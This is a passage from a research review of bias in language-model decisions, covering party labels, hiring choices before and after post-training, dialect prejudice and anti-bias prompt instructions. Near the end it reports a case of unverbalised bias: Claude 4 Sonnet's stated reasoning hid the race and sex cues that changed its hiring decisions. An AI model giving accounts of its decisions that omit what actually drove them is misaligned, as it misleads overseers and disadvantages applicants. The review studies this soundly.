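Party labels can change a model's judgement even when no applicant is involved. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used two GPT and two Llama models to repeat an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run on ten human coders in 2018. The models classified 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as a promise of a "modern and objective" immigration policy, as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Each model classified every statement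 five times: once without a party, and once each with the statement attributed to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and the far-right Freedom Party.

The Green label raised the share of statements classified as positive by 13.9 percentage points, and the Social Democratic label raised it by 6.7. The Freedom Party label lowered the positive share by 15.9 points and raised the negative share by 17.2. The People's Party label had a small negative effect that was significant in only some analyses.

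Human coders also judged Green statements more positively and Freedom Party statements more negatively, but the two centrist labels did not affect their judgments. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party labels influence models more than people. In their analysis comparing the two, the Green label raised the chance of a positive classification by 46 points for the models and 22 points for the human coders.

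The 46-point figure is for a statement of average tone. The models would usually call such a statement neutral, so a label can easily change their answer. Many of the 200 statements were clearer in tone, and across all of them the same label made a difference of about 14 points. To show that models are more biased than the human coders, the researchers would need the equivalent figure for the coders.

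The party label is also evidence about what a sentence means, since the Freedom Party probably means something stricter by a "modern" immigration policy than the Greens do. Whether a model should use that evidence depends on the task. A historian who wants to know what a party intended may want the model to use it, but a foundation grading scholarship applicants' written arguments would want the same argument to get the same grade, whoever made it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers did not test a decision like the foundation's, but their results give a reason to test one.

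A political label might also lead a model to assume too much about a person. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' predictions of what Republicans and Democrats believe with the answers that members of each party had given in surveys. Most of the models exaggerated the differences between the parties, and did so more than people who made the same predictions. A model that reads "Republican" on an application could therefore attribute views to the applicant that they do not hold. The study did not examine whether this would change a decision.

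### Why a political leaning does not establish discrimination

Researchers have published many more studies of the opinions that models express. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises several of them. Rozado gave 24 models eleven political questionnaires in 2024 and found that most answered to the left of centre. In a study of 43 models, 76% preferred the Democratic candidate in the 2024 American presidential race. A 2025 test with 2,500 political statements placed every model left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found a similar preference in Britain, where all of the ten models tested except Qwen chose a Labour candidate over a Conservative.

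A model's answers to political questions depend heavily on how the researcher asks. In *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), GPT-4o supported liberal value statements and opposed conservative ones, but it switched to supporting the conservative statements when researchers assigned it a Republican identity. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo agreed with political propositions least often when given no role, more often when told to play a Democrat, and most often when told to play a Republican. Another paper, cited in *Poli-Bias* (2026), argues that political audits partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the person asking seems to want.

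A different method can reverse the direction of the result. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) examined the emotions that three models associated with each party. All three associated trust more with Republicans than with Democrats, while the human participants did the opposite. Llama 3 and Mistral showed mild differences in the emotions they associated with the two parties, and Claude Haiku showed hardly any.

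The result also depends on what counts as the centre. Many questionnaires have a midpoint that may not match the views of any population. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares models with members of Congress, Supreme Court judges and American voters. A model could be left of a questionnaire's midpoint but close to the average voter, or the reverse.

Even a stable and well-measured political leaning would not show that a model discriminates. Suppose a model consistently gives left-wing answers about taxes. It would discriminate against a Republican loan applicant only if it detected the applicant's party and that information changed its decision. Its answers about taxes don't show that either would happen.

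The résumé experiment supports this distinction. Most models lean left on questionnaires, but the party gap was very large in Claude v1, much smaller in Claude 2 and barely detectable in Llama 2 13B. A leaning that most models share cannot by itself explain why the gap varied so much between them.

Conversely, a model could decline to state any political opinion and still reject applicants from one party, for example because its training text often mentions that party alongside misconduct. OpenAI, in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, and Anthropic have both published tests of political even-handedness. These tests assess how a chatbot answers when users raise political subjects, including whether it presents the case for a policy as fairly as the case against. Good results matter to people who use a chatbot to learn about politics. But the tests don't involve applications,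 so a model could do well on them and still give a party activist's application a lower score.

### How people treat applicants' politics

Research on human employers has also neglected politics. *How Do Recruiters Assess Applicants Who Express a Political Engagement?* (Moens, De Pessemier and Baert, 2024) cites a review of hiring experiments conducted between 2005 and 2020. The review included 143 studies on race, ethnicity and national origin, 72 on gender, 21 on religion and one on political affiliation.

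In that study, published in 2015, Gift and Gift sent applications to employers in two American counties in 2012. Employers in very conservative Collin County, Texas, were more likely to call back Republicans than Democrats, while those in very liberal Alameda County, California, were more likely to call back Democrats. An applicant at a disadvantage in one county could therefore have an advantage in the other. A single model with Claude v1's preference would have put Republicans at a disadvantage in both.

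People also favour their own party when they hand out money or services. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) recounts several studies, including one by Iyengar and Westwood in 2015, that used dictator games, in which one participant decides how to split a sum with another. Americans gave more to members of their own party than to members of the other. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021) asked people who should receive services such as housing, tuition assistance and life-saving treatment, and found the same preference. Among Democrats, it came partly from reluctance to help Republicans and partly from a wish to help other Democrats.

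People can be biased against a political view without opposing it, however. Moens and colleagues had 250 recruiters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, assess fictitious applicants. The recruiters rated politically active applicants as less creative, open-minded and empathetic than others. Applicants active in the right-wing nationalist party received the lowest ratings on these traits and were also rated less hireable. A fifth of the recruiters named that party as their first choice, but the researchers found no sign that recruiters' politics changed their ratings. Recruiters may have been guessing how colleagues and customers would react. If people can penalise a view they share, a model's stated opinions are an even less reliable guide to how it will treat applicants.

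In China, the relevant political divide is between supporters and critics of the regime. *Does ideology influence hiring in China?* combined a résumé experiment with a survey of hiring managers. Firms penalised applicants who supported Western democracy but did not reward those who expressed the official ideology. The penalty was largest in innovative industries that the government considers strategically important, such as AI. An audit that compared only Democrats and Republicans would miss this kind of discrimination.

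These studies cannot show whether models are more or less politically biased than people, because nobody has given both the same applications. The Flemish experiment does suggest a better test for models than Veldanda and colleagues could run in 2023. Each recruiter assessed five résumés. Half of the résumés listed no activities outside work except ordinary hobbies, a quarter listed a role such as treasurer in the local branch of one of seven parties, and a quarter listed a similar role in a non-political body, such as a carnival committee or a food bank.

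An audit of a model could use the same three groups to distinguish a penalty for any political activity from a penalty for one party, with the non-political treasurer as the baseline. The signal would also resemble something an applicant might write. The law protects political affiliation in some places, and an employer there would need this distinction to know whether a model was treating parties unequally or just preferring applicants who kept politics off their résumés.

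## Where do the disparities come from?

An experiment that changes only a name or a label can show that a model responds to an attribute, but not why. The cause could be the pre-training text or post-training, and the two may push in opposite directions. Tamkin and colleagues suggested that training meant to counter racism and sexism had generalised too far. Gaebler and colleagues also suspected post-training, but neither team compared a model before and after post-training.

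A model might also use group membership as evidence about something the application leaves out, such as ability. Economists call this statistical discrimination when employers do it. Finally, a model may respond to an indirect cue to someone's group, such as dialect, even if it treats people well when their group is stated. These causes can combine. For example, pre-training may create an association that post-training suppresses only in the most obvious cases.

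### Models before and after post-training

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the largest test of these explanations. The researchers had 29 models choose between job candidates in 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. Twenty of the models were post-trained and nine were not. The researchers formed ten matched pairs, each with a post-trained model and a pre-trained version of the same design.

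The study generated 100 candidates for each occupation, drawing their education, experience, grades and skills from public statistics. Each candidate's résumé had eight versions, each stating a different combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not disabled. A model read the job requirements and the résumés of two different candidates, then answered "1" or "2" to choose one. Each model made 70,800 choices.

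The two candidates differed in qualifications as well as group, so the researchers separated the effects with a regression:

ln(P(choose *i*) / P(choose *j*)) = *b* × (difference in group) + *c* × (difference in qualifications)

The full version has a separate weight for each attribute and each qualification, and accounts for which résumé came first. The weight *b* measures how much being a woman, for example, changes the log-odds of being chosen over a man with the same qualifications.

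Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, which means they would choose the woman about 53% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise evenly matched. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. All 20 models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. The effect of disability varied between models, and some favoured disabled candidates, but the average penalty was significant.

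Human employers behave differently from the models. Wang and colleagues compare the models with a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments, in which employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, disabled applicants 41% fewer than non-disabled ones, and women 4% more than men. Other experiments suggest smaller gaps. The one by Kline, Rose and Walters on large American firms implies a racial gap of only about 9%, and another found a disability gap of 26%. The comparison is loose, because the models had to choose between two people whose race was stated, while Kline, Rose and Walters signalled race through applicants' names. But even in the lower estimates, employers favoured White applicants over Black ones, so the models did not simply copy human hiring decisions.

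The matched pairs show what changed in post-training. The table gives the change in log-odds for each attribute and qualification.

| | Pre-trained | Post-trained | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.026 | +0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 4.3 |
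| Grades one standard deviation higher | +0.142 | +0.496 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | +0.088 | +0.295 | 3.4 |
| General skills one standard deviation higher | +0.074 | +0.304 | 4.1 |

Wang and colleagues express these changes as increases of 396% in the advantage for women, 413% in the advantage for Black candidates and 152% in the penalty for disabled candidates. They conclude that post-training causes both the demographic effects and the differences between the groups.

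### Did post-training create these preferences?

The percentages are large partly because the starting points are close to zero. The pre-trained models barely responded to qualifications either. Their choices were close to random, and the regression explained almost none of the variation in them. A small effect of race or sex before post-training may therefore show only that the model was not doing the task.

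Post-training taught the models to do the task, and the weights on qualifications rose by 235% to 352%, to about 3.4 to 4.5 times their pre-trained values. If post-training had only made the models' choices less random, every weight would have grown by the same factor. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew slightly more than the weights on qualifications, but the pre-trained estimates are imprecise. The margin of error on the pre-trained advantage for Black candidates alone allows for growth to anywhere from less than four to more than nine times its original value.

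Post-training increased the disability penalty, but increased the weight on every qualification proportionally more. Before post-training, a disability counted against a candidate about as much as a drop of 0.24 standard deviations in grades, and afterwards about as much as a drop of 0.18.

The absolute size still matters to an applicant because it determines how often the label changes the outcome. The matched pairs are good evidence that these models discriminate more after post-training than before, but much weaker evidence that post-training created a new preference. The comparison also cannot show which part of post-training was responsible for the increase.

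*Monocultural Biases* includes some pre-trained models that already respond to qualifications, which make a better test. Its ten models chose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, with names signalling race and sex and graduation dates signalling age. Four of the models (Ernie 4.5, Falcon H1, GLM 4 and Qwen 3.5) gave substantial weight to matching skills even before post-training. After post-training, the effects of race and sex in these four rose in some cases and fell in others, with little change on average. The larger increases in the advantage for women were in Gemma 3, Granite 4 and Nemotron Nano 3, whose pre-trained versions gave skills little weight. We would expect this pattern if post-training mostly made existing preferences visible, though four models are too few to settle the matter.

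However, a model that ignores qualifications can still be influenced by a candidate's name. The pre-trained version of Granite 4 gave almost no weight to skills but chose Black candidates 6.5 percentage points less often than White ones. For Gemma 3, the gap was 7.1 points. Post-training brought both gaps close to zero, which looks like a successful correction. The average shift towards Black candidates across all ten models was 1.5 points, but it nearly disappears when these two are excluded.

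Neither study shows post-training turning a clear preference for White candidates into a clear preference for Black ones, which is what "overcorrection" suggests. The pre-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested already leaned slightly towards Black candidates and women. In *Monocultural Biases*, the models with a strong preference for White candidates ended up roughly neutral.

### Group membership as evidence of ability

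Statistical discrimination can work for or against an applicant. Suppose an employer expects disabled people to have had fewer opportunities. If a disabled applicant and a non-disabled applicant have the same strong record, the employer may credit the disabled applicant with more ability, assuming that person had more to overcome. If neither has a record, the employer may rely on low expectations of disabled people and prefer the non-disabled applicant.

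Wang and colleagues found both patterns. In post-trained models, a one-standard-deviation increase in general skills raised a non-disabled White man's log-odds by 0.19. The same increase raised the log-odds of candidates who were women, Black or disabled by a further 0.12 to 0.14. The matched pairs suggest that post-training more than tripled this extra gain for women and Black candidates and more than doubled it for disabled candidates. Post-training also introduced an extra gain from work experience for women and Black candidates, but not for disabled candidates.

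The second pattern appeared when candidates had no work experience. Their résumés had no employment section, so they also lacked the general skills that appeared in descriptions of past jobs. Without that information, the advantage for women in post-trained models fell from about 15% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew from about 7% to 11%. The advantage for Black candidates also shrank, though not significantly. Women and Black candidates still did better than the comparison group, and only disabled candidates did worse.

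These two mechanisms do not explain why disabled candidates lose overall. Wang and colleagues calculate that post-training raised the log-odds of a disabled candidate with average qualifications by 0.037 through the higher return to credentials and lowered them by 0.015 through missing information. Together, these effects produce a small gain, but the total effect of post-training on disabled candidates was a loss of 0.053. Most of the penalty must come from something else in how the models respond to the disability label.

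A model could also produce much the same patterns without drawing any conclusion about ability, if it had learned to prefer a disadvantaged candidate when the résumé gave it a reason to. If the models do draw such conclusions, Wang and colleagues leave open whether those conclusions are accurate.

### Why disabled candidates fare worse

The disability penalty was largest in occupations where disabled workers are most common. Post-trained models chose disabled candidates about 4% less often than others in occupations with the smallest share of disabled workers, and about 9% less often in those with the largest share. Unfamiliarity with disabled people in a particular job is therefore unlikely to explain the penalty.

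Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose developer has published all of its training data. They used language models to classify about 110,000 examples meant to teach safe behaviour, and checked samples of the results against human judgements. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, compared with 5.1% for race and 5.8% for gender. The differences were larger among examples that argued for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

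A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers called activations. The researchers then changed one label in a résumé, for example from not disabled to disabled, and measured how far the activations at each layer moved towards choosing that candidate. At the last layer of the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training shifted this measure by +0.44 for race, +0.27 for gender and −0.08 for disability. It had almost no effect at the early layers.

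The three groups rank in the same order in the arguments for equality and in the internal shifts, with race first and disability last, but three groups have only six possible orders, so a match would happen by chance one time in six. The last layer also feeds directly into the answer, so a measurement there nearly restates the model's decision. It shows that the label counts against disabled candidates but doesn't explain why it does.

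Testing the explanation would require training the same model again with more examples about disability and checking whether the penalty shrinks. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a similar design to study 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is worded. They trained two pre-trained models on each other's post-training data as well as their own. Models with the same pre-training resembled each other more than models with the same post-training data did. Most of these biases have nothing to do with discrimination, but the result is a reason not to assume that post-training data determines how a model treats disabled people.

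#### The penalty for older applicants

Post-training has a more consistent effect on age than on race or sex. In *Monocultural Biases*, post-training lowered the chances of being chosen for applicants over 45, relative to those under 35, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The penalty grew in eight of the ten models. After post-training, all ten chose older applicants less often than younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 points.

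Olmo 3's developer also released versions of the model from intermediate stages of post-training, so the researchers could see when this happened. The age penalty rose from 5 points to 10 during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. It barely changed in the later stages, when the model learned from comparisons between answers and from tasks with checkable results. The weight the model gave to skills also increased most during supervised fine-tuning, so the same training that made the model better at choosing between candidates may have made it penalise age more.

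The model's small preference for Black names disappeared in the same stage. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that post-training shifted an Olmo 3 model's activations towards Black candidates when the résumé stated their race. The methods differ too much for a firm comparison, but the difference in results would make sense if post-training mainly changes how a model responds to explicit labels.

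### Prejudice against a dialect

The best-known evidence that post-training can miss indirect cues is *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), a version of which appeared in *Nature*. The researchers tested 12 versions of five older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with tweets in African American English and in standard American English. In one setting the two texts had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to different words in a description of the speaker.

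When asked directly about Black people, GPT-4 produced words such as "passionate" and "intelligent". For speakers of African American English, its top words included "suspicious" and "aggressive". The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard instead of professor or economist. In a hypothetical criminal trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

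These figures don't predict real verdicts, because no court would decide a case on a tweet. But they show that a model's statements about a group can be a poor guide to how it treats members of that group. Hofmann and colleagues also report that a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar does not adequately explain the results.

They trace the prejudice to pre-training text, which includes mockery of the way Black Americans speak. Developers filter out open racism and train models not to express it, but at the time had no comparable measures against dialect prejudice. A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, fits this account. When race was stated, the words the models associated with Black people improved from −0.22 to +1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, while the words they associated with the dialect stayed at about −1.1.

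GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in other ways, so Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a more controlled test. They trained the small model Llama 3 8B using three methods of learning from human preferences and a dataset meant to make models helpful and harmless. None of the methods changed the model's associations with African American English much, while associations with explicit racial labels were easier to shift. But even before this training, Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with the dialect. The study also did not test any decisions.

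Newer models still penalise African American English. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When he changed only the name in a short biography, every model rated Black people as more hireable than White people, by an average of 3 percentage points. When he rewrote a person's introduction in African American English, every model rated the writer as less hireable, by an average of 30 points. Törnberg suggests that post-training overcorrected the bias that auditors look for most often and left less visible ones in place. In support of this, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, despite rating them as more hireable.

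Törnberg did not test any model before post-training, so this remains an interpretation. The 30-point gap also doesn't separate race from formality. An employer might mark down a very casual introduction from anyone, and he had no equally casual version in standard English for comparison. The effect of dialect on hiring could therefore be smaller than 30 points, though an applicant who writes that way would still face the whole penalty.

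In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose that post-training might work only on explicit cues because its safeguards may depend on the model recognising that a request involves race. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When asked directly, the post-trained model rarely agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or other negative ideas. But when it had to pair "black" and "white" with good and bad words, it gave "black" the bad ones 91% of the time, up from 64% before post-training. Activations in a smaller Llama 3 model suggested that it was interpreting the words as colours rather than races.

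On that reading, the result is also weaker evidence of racial bias, because linking the colour black with bad things is not a judgement about people. When Sun and colleagues replaced the colour words with typical Black and White names, the post-trained model assigned the bad words to the Black names 38.5% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance.

Stating a person's group does not always reduce bias, either. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that all the models tested were biased against dialect speakers in both word associations and decisions. Calling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing the model a sentence in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found the reverse for Black Americans. One possible reason is that developers have trained models extensively on how to talk about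 race, but probably much less on how to talk about speakers of German dialects.

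## Do instructions against bias work?

The cheapest way to reduce a disparity is to tell the model not to discriminate. A prompt intervention is text added to the request for this purpose, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. An employer or bank can use one with a commercial model that it cannot retrain. The first large test gave encouraging results, but in later tests, with prompts closer to what an employer might write, similar instructions sometimes left large gaps.

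### The legal warning that worked on Claude 2.0

Tamkin and colleagues tried ten interventions on Claude 2.0, using the same 70 kinds of decision in which it had favoured women and non-White people and disfavoured people over 60. Seven were statements added to the end of the question:

- Three told the model that it was important for race, gender and age not to influence the decision. They differed only in whether the word "really" appeared once, twice or four times.
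- One told it that the user did not support affirmative action.
- A legal warning ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them, and added that either would have legal consequences.
- A redaction request explained that the profile included personal details because of a technical quirk. It asked the model to decide as if someone had removed them.
- The last combined the legal point with the redaction request.

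The other three interventions changed how the model was asked to answer. One had it think in writing about how to avoid bias before it decided. Another added a statement that the model's biases tended to favour historically disadvantaged groups. The third, a control, asked for an unbiased answer without written thinking.

The legal warning, the redaction request and their combination generally reduced the average discrimination score the most. With either of the first two, it fell to about 0.15. If the baseline person, a 60-year-old White man, had a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of 0.15 would give the person compared with him a chance of about 54%. If his chance were 90%, the other person's would be about 91%. The 0.15 is an average over seven attributes, so the effect of any one could be larger.

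An instruction can remove discrimination and still make the decisions worse, for example by making the model reject everybody. Tamkin and colleagues' questions had no agreed answers to check the decisions against, so they measured how closely the model's new decision probabilities tracked the original ones. The correlation was about 92% for the legal warning and the redaction request, where 100% would mean that the two sets of probabilities rose and fell together perfectly.

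The 92% is a correlation, not the share of decisions that stayed the same. It would be 100% even if an instruction cut everyone's chances by ten percentage points. Each question also described only one profile, with different ages, races and genders filled in, so the check cannot show whether Claude 2.0 could still tell a strong loan applicant from a weak one after reading the legal warning.

Instructions meant to reduce bias can also change the overall approval rate. Gerszberg and colleagues asked their models to give a reason for each hiring decision, hoping to reduce bias. This did not reduce bias consistently, but it made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, depending on the version of the test. An employer who measured only the gap between men and women would not have noticed this drop.

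A single sentence against bias also helped in the mortgage study by Bowen and colleagues. It closed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap, though not its gap in interest rates. But with Claude 2.0, rewriting the question in a different style, for example as an emotional plea, changed the discrimination score about as much as switching from one intervention to another. If wording unrelated to fairness can matter that much, an instruction that works with one prompt may not work with the next.

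### When the prompt describes a real employer

Karvonen and Marks tested this possibility in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They took up to 120 real information technology résumés from the collection that Veldanda and colleagues had used, and varied the names and pronouns to signal a Black or White man or woman. Each model acted as a screening agent and decided whether to interview the candidate.

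Every request included one of four instructions against bias. The first was a two-sentence reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second was a slightly adapted version of the legal warning from the Claude 2.0 study. The third told the model to look for hidden assumptions in its assessment, and the fourth was a long statement about equal opportunity. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are averages across all four instructions.

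The instructions seemed to work when the prompt was simple. The racial gap was about 2 percentage points or less in all seven models tested, though GPT-4o still advanced women almost 4 points more often than men. Karvonen and Marks then named the employer as Meta, gave the job's locations and added a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, a model anyone can download, rose from 2 points to between 11 and 12 in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models also favoured Black candidates, by 6 to 9 points.

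The added text affected some models less than others. The gap reached about 10 points in Gemma 3 12B, but only 4 in the larger Gemma 3 27B and 2 in Gemma 2 27B. The models' ranking also changed between prompts. When the employer was General Motors and the prompt demanded exceptional candidates, Mistral's gap was about 6 points and Gemma 2's about 5. A company that chose Gemma 2 for its small gap with Meta's text would have seen a larger one with this prompt.

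#### Were the models only being stricter?

The company text also made the models advance fewer candidates. Mistral advanced 87% with the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's text. Gaps tend to be small when a model advances nearly everyone, so the lower acceptance rate alone could explain some of their growth.

Log-odds help separate the effect of the stricter standard from the influence of race. Mistral's racial gap in log-odds was about 0.17 with the simple prompt and about 0.49 with the company text. If it had stayed at 0.17, the stricter standard would have raised the gap from 2 percentage points to about 4. The gap grew by more than that because race had more influence on the decision.

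The table shows how the commercial models responded as the prompt changed. The first number is the racial gap in favour of Black candidates, in percentage points, and the number in brackets is the share of candidates the model advanced. Karvonen and Marks used Claude 4 Sonnet for the first two rows and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the rest.

| Prompt | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
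| Simple, yes or no | 1 (84%) | 0 (80%) | 1 (75%) |
| Meta's text, yes or no | 9 (68%) | 8 (49%) | 7 (59%) |
| Meta's text, with written reasoning | 2 (84%) | 0 (87%) | 4 (80%) |
| Meta's text, with written reasoning, top 10% only | 8 (62%) | 7 (47%) | 5 (20%) |

In the third row, the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answered. Karvonen and Marks report that this eliminated the bias. That fairly describes Gemini's result but not GPT-4o's, where the gap in log-odds was about 0.27 without the reasoning and 0.24 with it. GPT-4o's gap in points shrank mainly because the model advanced more people with the reasoning. Claude's result is hard to interpret because the model changed along with the prompt.

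For the last row, the researchers told the models that more than 200 people had applied, only ten could get an interview, and only candidates in roughly the top 10% should pass. The gaps in Claude and Gemini came back. None of the added text mentioned race, and employers often say they only want the best candidates.

#### No instruction was best for every model

The average across the four instructions hides how differently they performed. The next table gives the racial gap in favour of Black candidates under each one, with Meta's text and a yes-or-no answer.

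| Instruction | Mistral Small 24B | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short legal reminder | 14.4 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Legal warning from the Claude 2.0 study | 4.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Look for hidden assumptions | 14.9 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Long statement on equal opportunity | 13.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 |

Of the four instructions, the short reminder left the smallest racial gap in GPT-4o and the largest in Claude. The legal warning left the smallest gap in Mistral and Claude but nearly the largest in Gemini. Each figure comes from only about 220 to 240 pairs of candidates, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Even so, an employer couldn't use the table to choose an instruction without testing it. Testing for race alone wouldn't be enough either, because the short reminder left GPT-4o with a racial gap of 1.3 points but a gap of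 7.9 points in favour of women.

The legal warning and the long statement both explicitly rule out favouring disadvantaged groups, yet the gaps remained. This makes it less likely that the models treated an instruction not to discriminate as a request to help minorities. But the published tables contain only requests with an instruction, so we can't tell whether the instructions reduced a larger gap, had no effect, or widened it.

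Karvonen and Marks also suspected that the company text was causing the preference for Black and female candidates, because Meta's careers page talks about employing people from all backgrounds. They deleted the section on accessibility and engagement, where most of this language appears, and ran the commercial models again. The preference persisted at a similar size. It also appeared when the employer was Palantir and the job was in Texas. The remaining Meta text still named the company and included principles such as serving everyone, so the test rules out the deleted section as the main cause but not every association with the employer.

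Removing names from the résumés did not solve the problem either. In another test, the researchers added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Despite the instructions, Mistral and Gemma 3 12B advanced candidates from the historically Black colleges about 8 percentage points more often. A college can suggest prestige as well as race, so race may not explain the whole gap.

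These prompts were still simpler than real ones. They did not include a detailed job description, and all the jobs were in information technology. Karvonen and Marks concluded that instructions were too fragile to rely on. They instead used affine concept editing, which changes the model's internal activations rather than its prompt.

### Reasons that never mention race

An employer could catch a model ignoring instructions against bias by reading its reasoning, but only if the bias appeared there. To check whether it did, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o for words related to race and gender in the settings where those models had shown significant bias. They also had GPT-4o review the same texts. Neither method found a case in which race or gender appeared as a reason.

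They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length. Claude rejected almost everyone under the "top 10%" text, so the researchers used a milder version of the text, with 20 interview places for more than 200 applicants. With this version, Claude advanced 39% of candidates. It advanced Black candidates more often than White candidates, and women more often than men, by 10 to 11 percentage points. On 63 résumés, its decision changed when the name and pronouns changed, and it did not acknowledge race or sex in its reasoning for any of these résumés.

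One of these résumés described an IT specialist with an engineering degree and about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, Claude described the experience as government-focused but transferable and recommended an interview. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, it rejected him, citing the same government background as a reason he might not be in the top tier. Both times, it also noted that the résumé could look more polished.

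Each explanation seems reasonable by itself, and the problem shows only when the two are compared. This is an example of unverbalised bias, in which an attribute changes a model's decisions but rarely appears in its written reasoning. Some of the 63 changes may be ordinary variation between runs, in which case race and sex played no part and the reasoning left nothing out. Random variation is unlikely to explain all of them, because it would not favour the same groups so consistently.

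The result is also relevant to instructions to think about bias before deciding. Such an instruction may change the decision, as written reasoning did for Gemini, but the text the model writes in response is not evidence that it complied. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models using anonymised résumés, asking for a rationale tended to increase bias, though the effect differed between models.

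### The same questions in Dutch

Researchers have since used the 70 questions from Tamkin and colleagues to test other models. For *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security, which needs to know whether it can use language models without marginalising the people it serves. They removed the American references, translated the questions into Dutch, and gave both the English and Dutch versions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The applicants were 25, 45 or 65 years old, male or female, and had one of six backgrounds, including Turkish, Moroccan and African-American.

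When the question stated these details, both models generally favoured women, younger people and African-American applicants in both languages. The differences between backgrounds could be large when a model was not nearly certain to answer "yes" or "no". On the ten Dutch questions where this was true of GPT-4o, African-American applicants were 19 percentage points more likely to get a "yes" than European-American applicants.

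Huijzer and Chen then tried five instructions. One set out rules of equality, one stressed the harm a wrong decision could do to someone's life, and one told the model it was an expert in unbiased decisions. The other two combined the rules with the expert role, and the longer one also told the model to first identify the relevant facts, free of any demographic influence, and then decide on those facts alone.

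This longest instruction worked best, but it cut the difference between the most and least favoured groups by only about 27% on average. A cut of that size would reduce the 19-point gap to about 14 points. On average, the instructions reduced the difference by about 15% when the question stated a person's background and gender, and by about 9% when a name implied them. All five reduced bias in GPT-4o's English answers, but the results for GPT-3.5 were mixed.

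These results look much worse than those for Claude 2.0, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Huijzer and Chen measured the distance between the two most extreme groups, which stays large if even one group does unusually well or badly. They also wrote new instructions instead of reusing the legal warning or the redaction request. The weaker effect could therefore come from the models, the instructions or the measure. Still, the results show that a plausible, carefully written instruction can leave most of a disparity in place, even on the short, tidy questions where the earlier instructions had succeeded.

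The study also tested whether bias could enter through summaries that a caseworker might use. The models summarised each request, a script masked the words that revealed the person's group, and the models then made a decision from the masked summary. The person's background and gender made no significant difference to these decisions. Age made a significant difference only with GPT-3.5's English summaries, which may be chance given the number of comparisons. However, the original texts were only about 120 words long, so the models had little to leave out, and summarising a long case file would be a harder test.

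### A newer test with Japanese résumés

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested an instruction on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, in an entirely Japanese setting. They had Claude convert 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 men's and 12 women's names. The models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare. Without the instruction, they scored women 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé.

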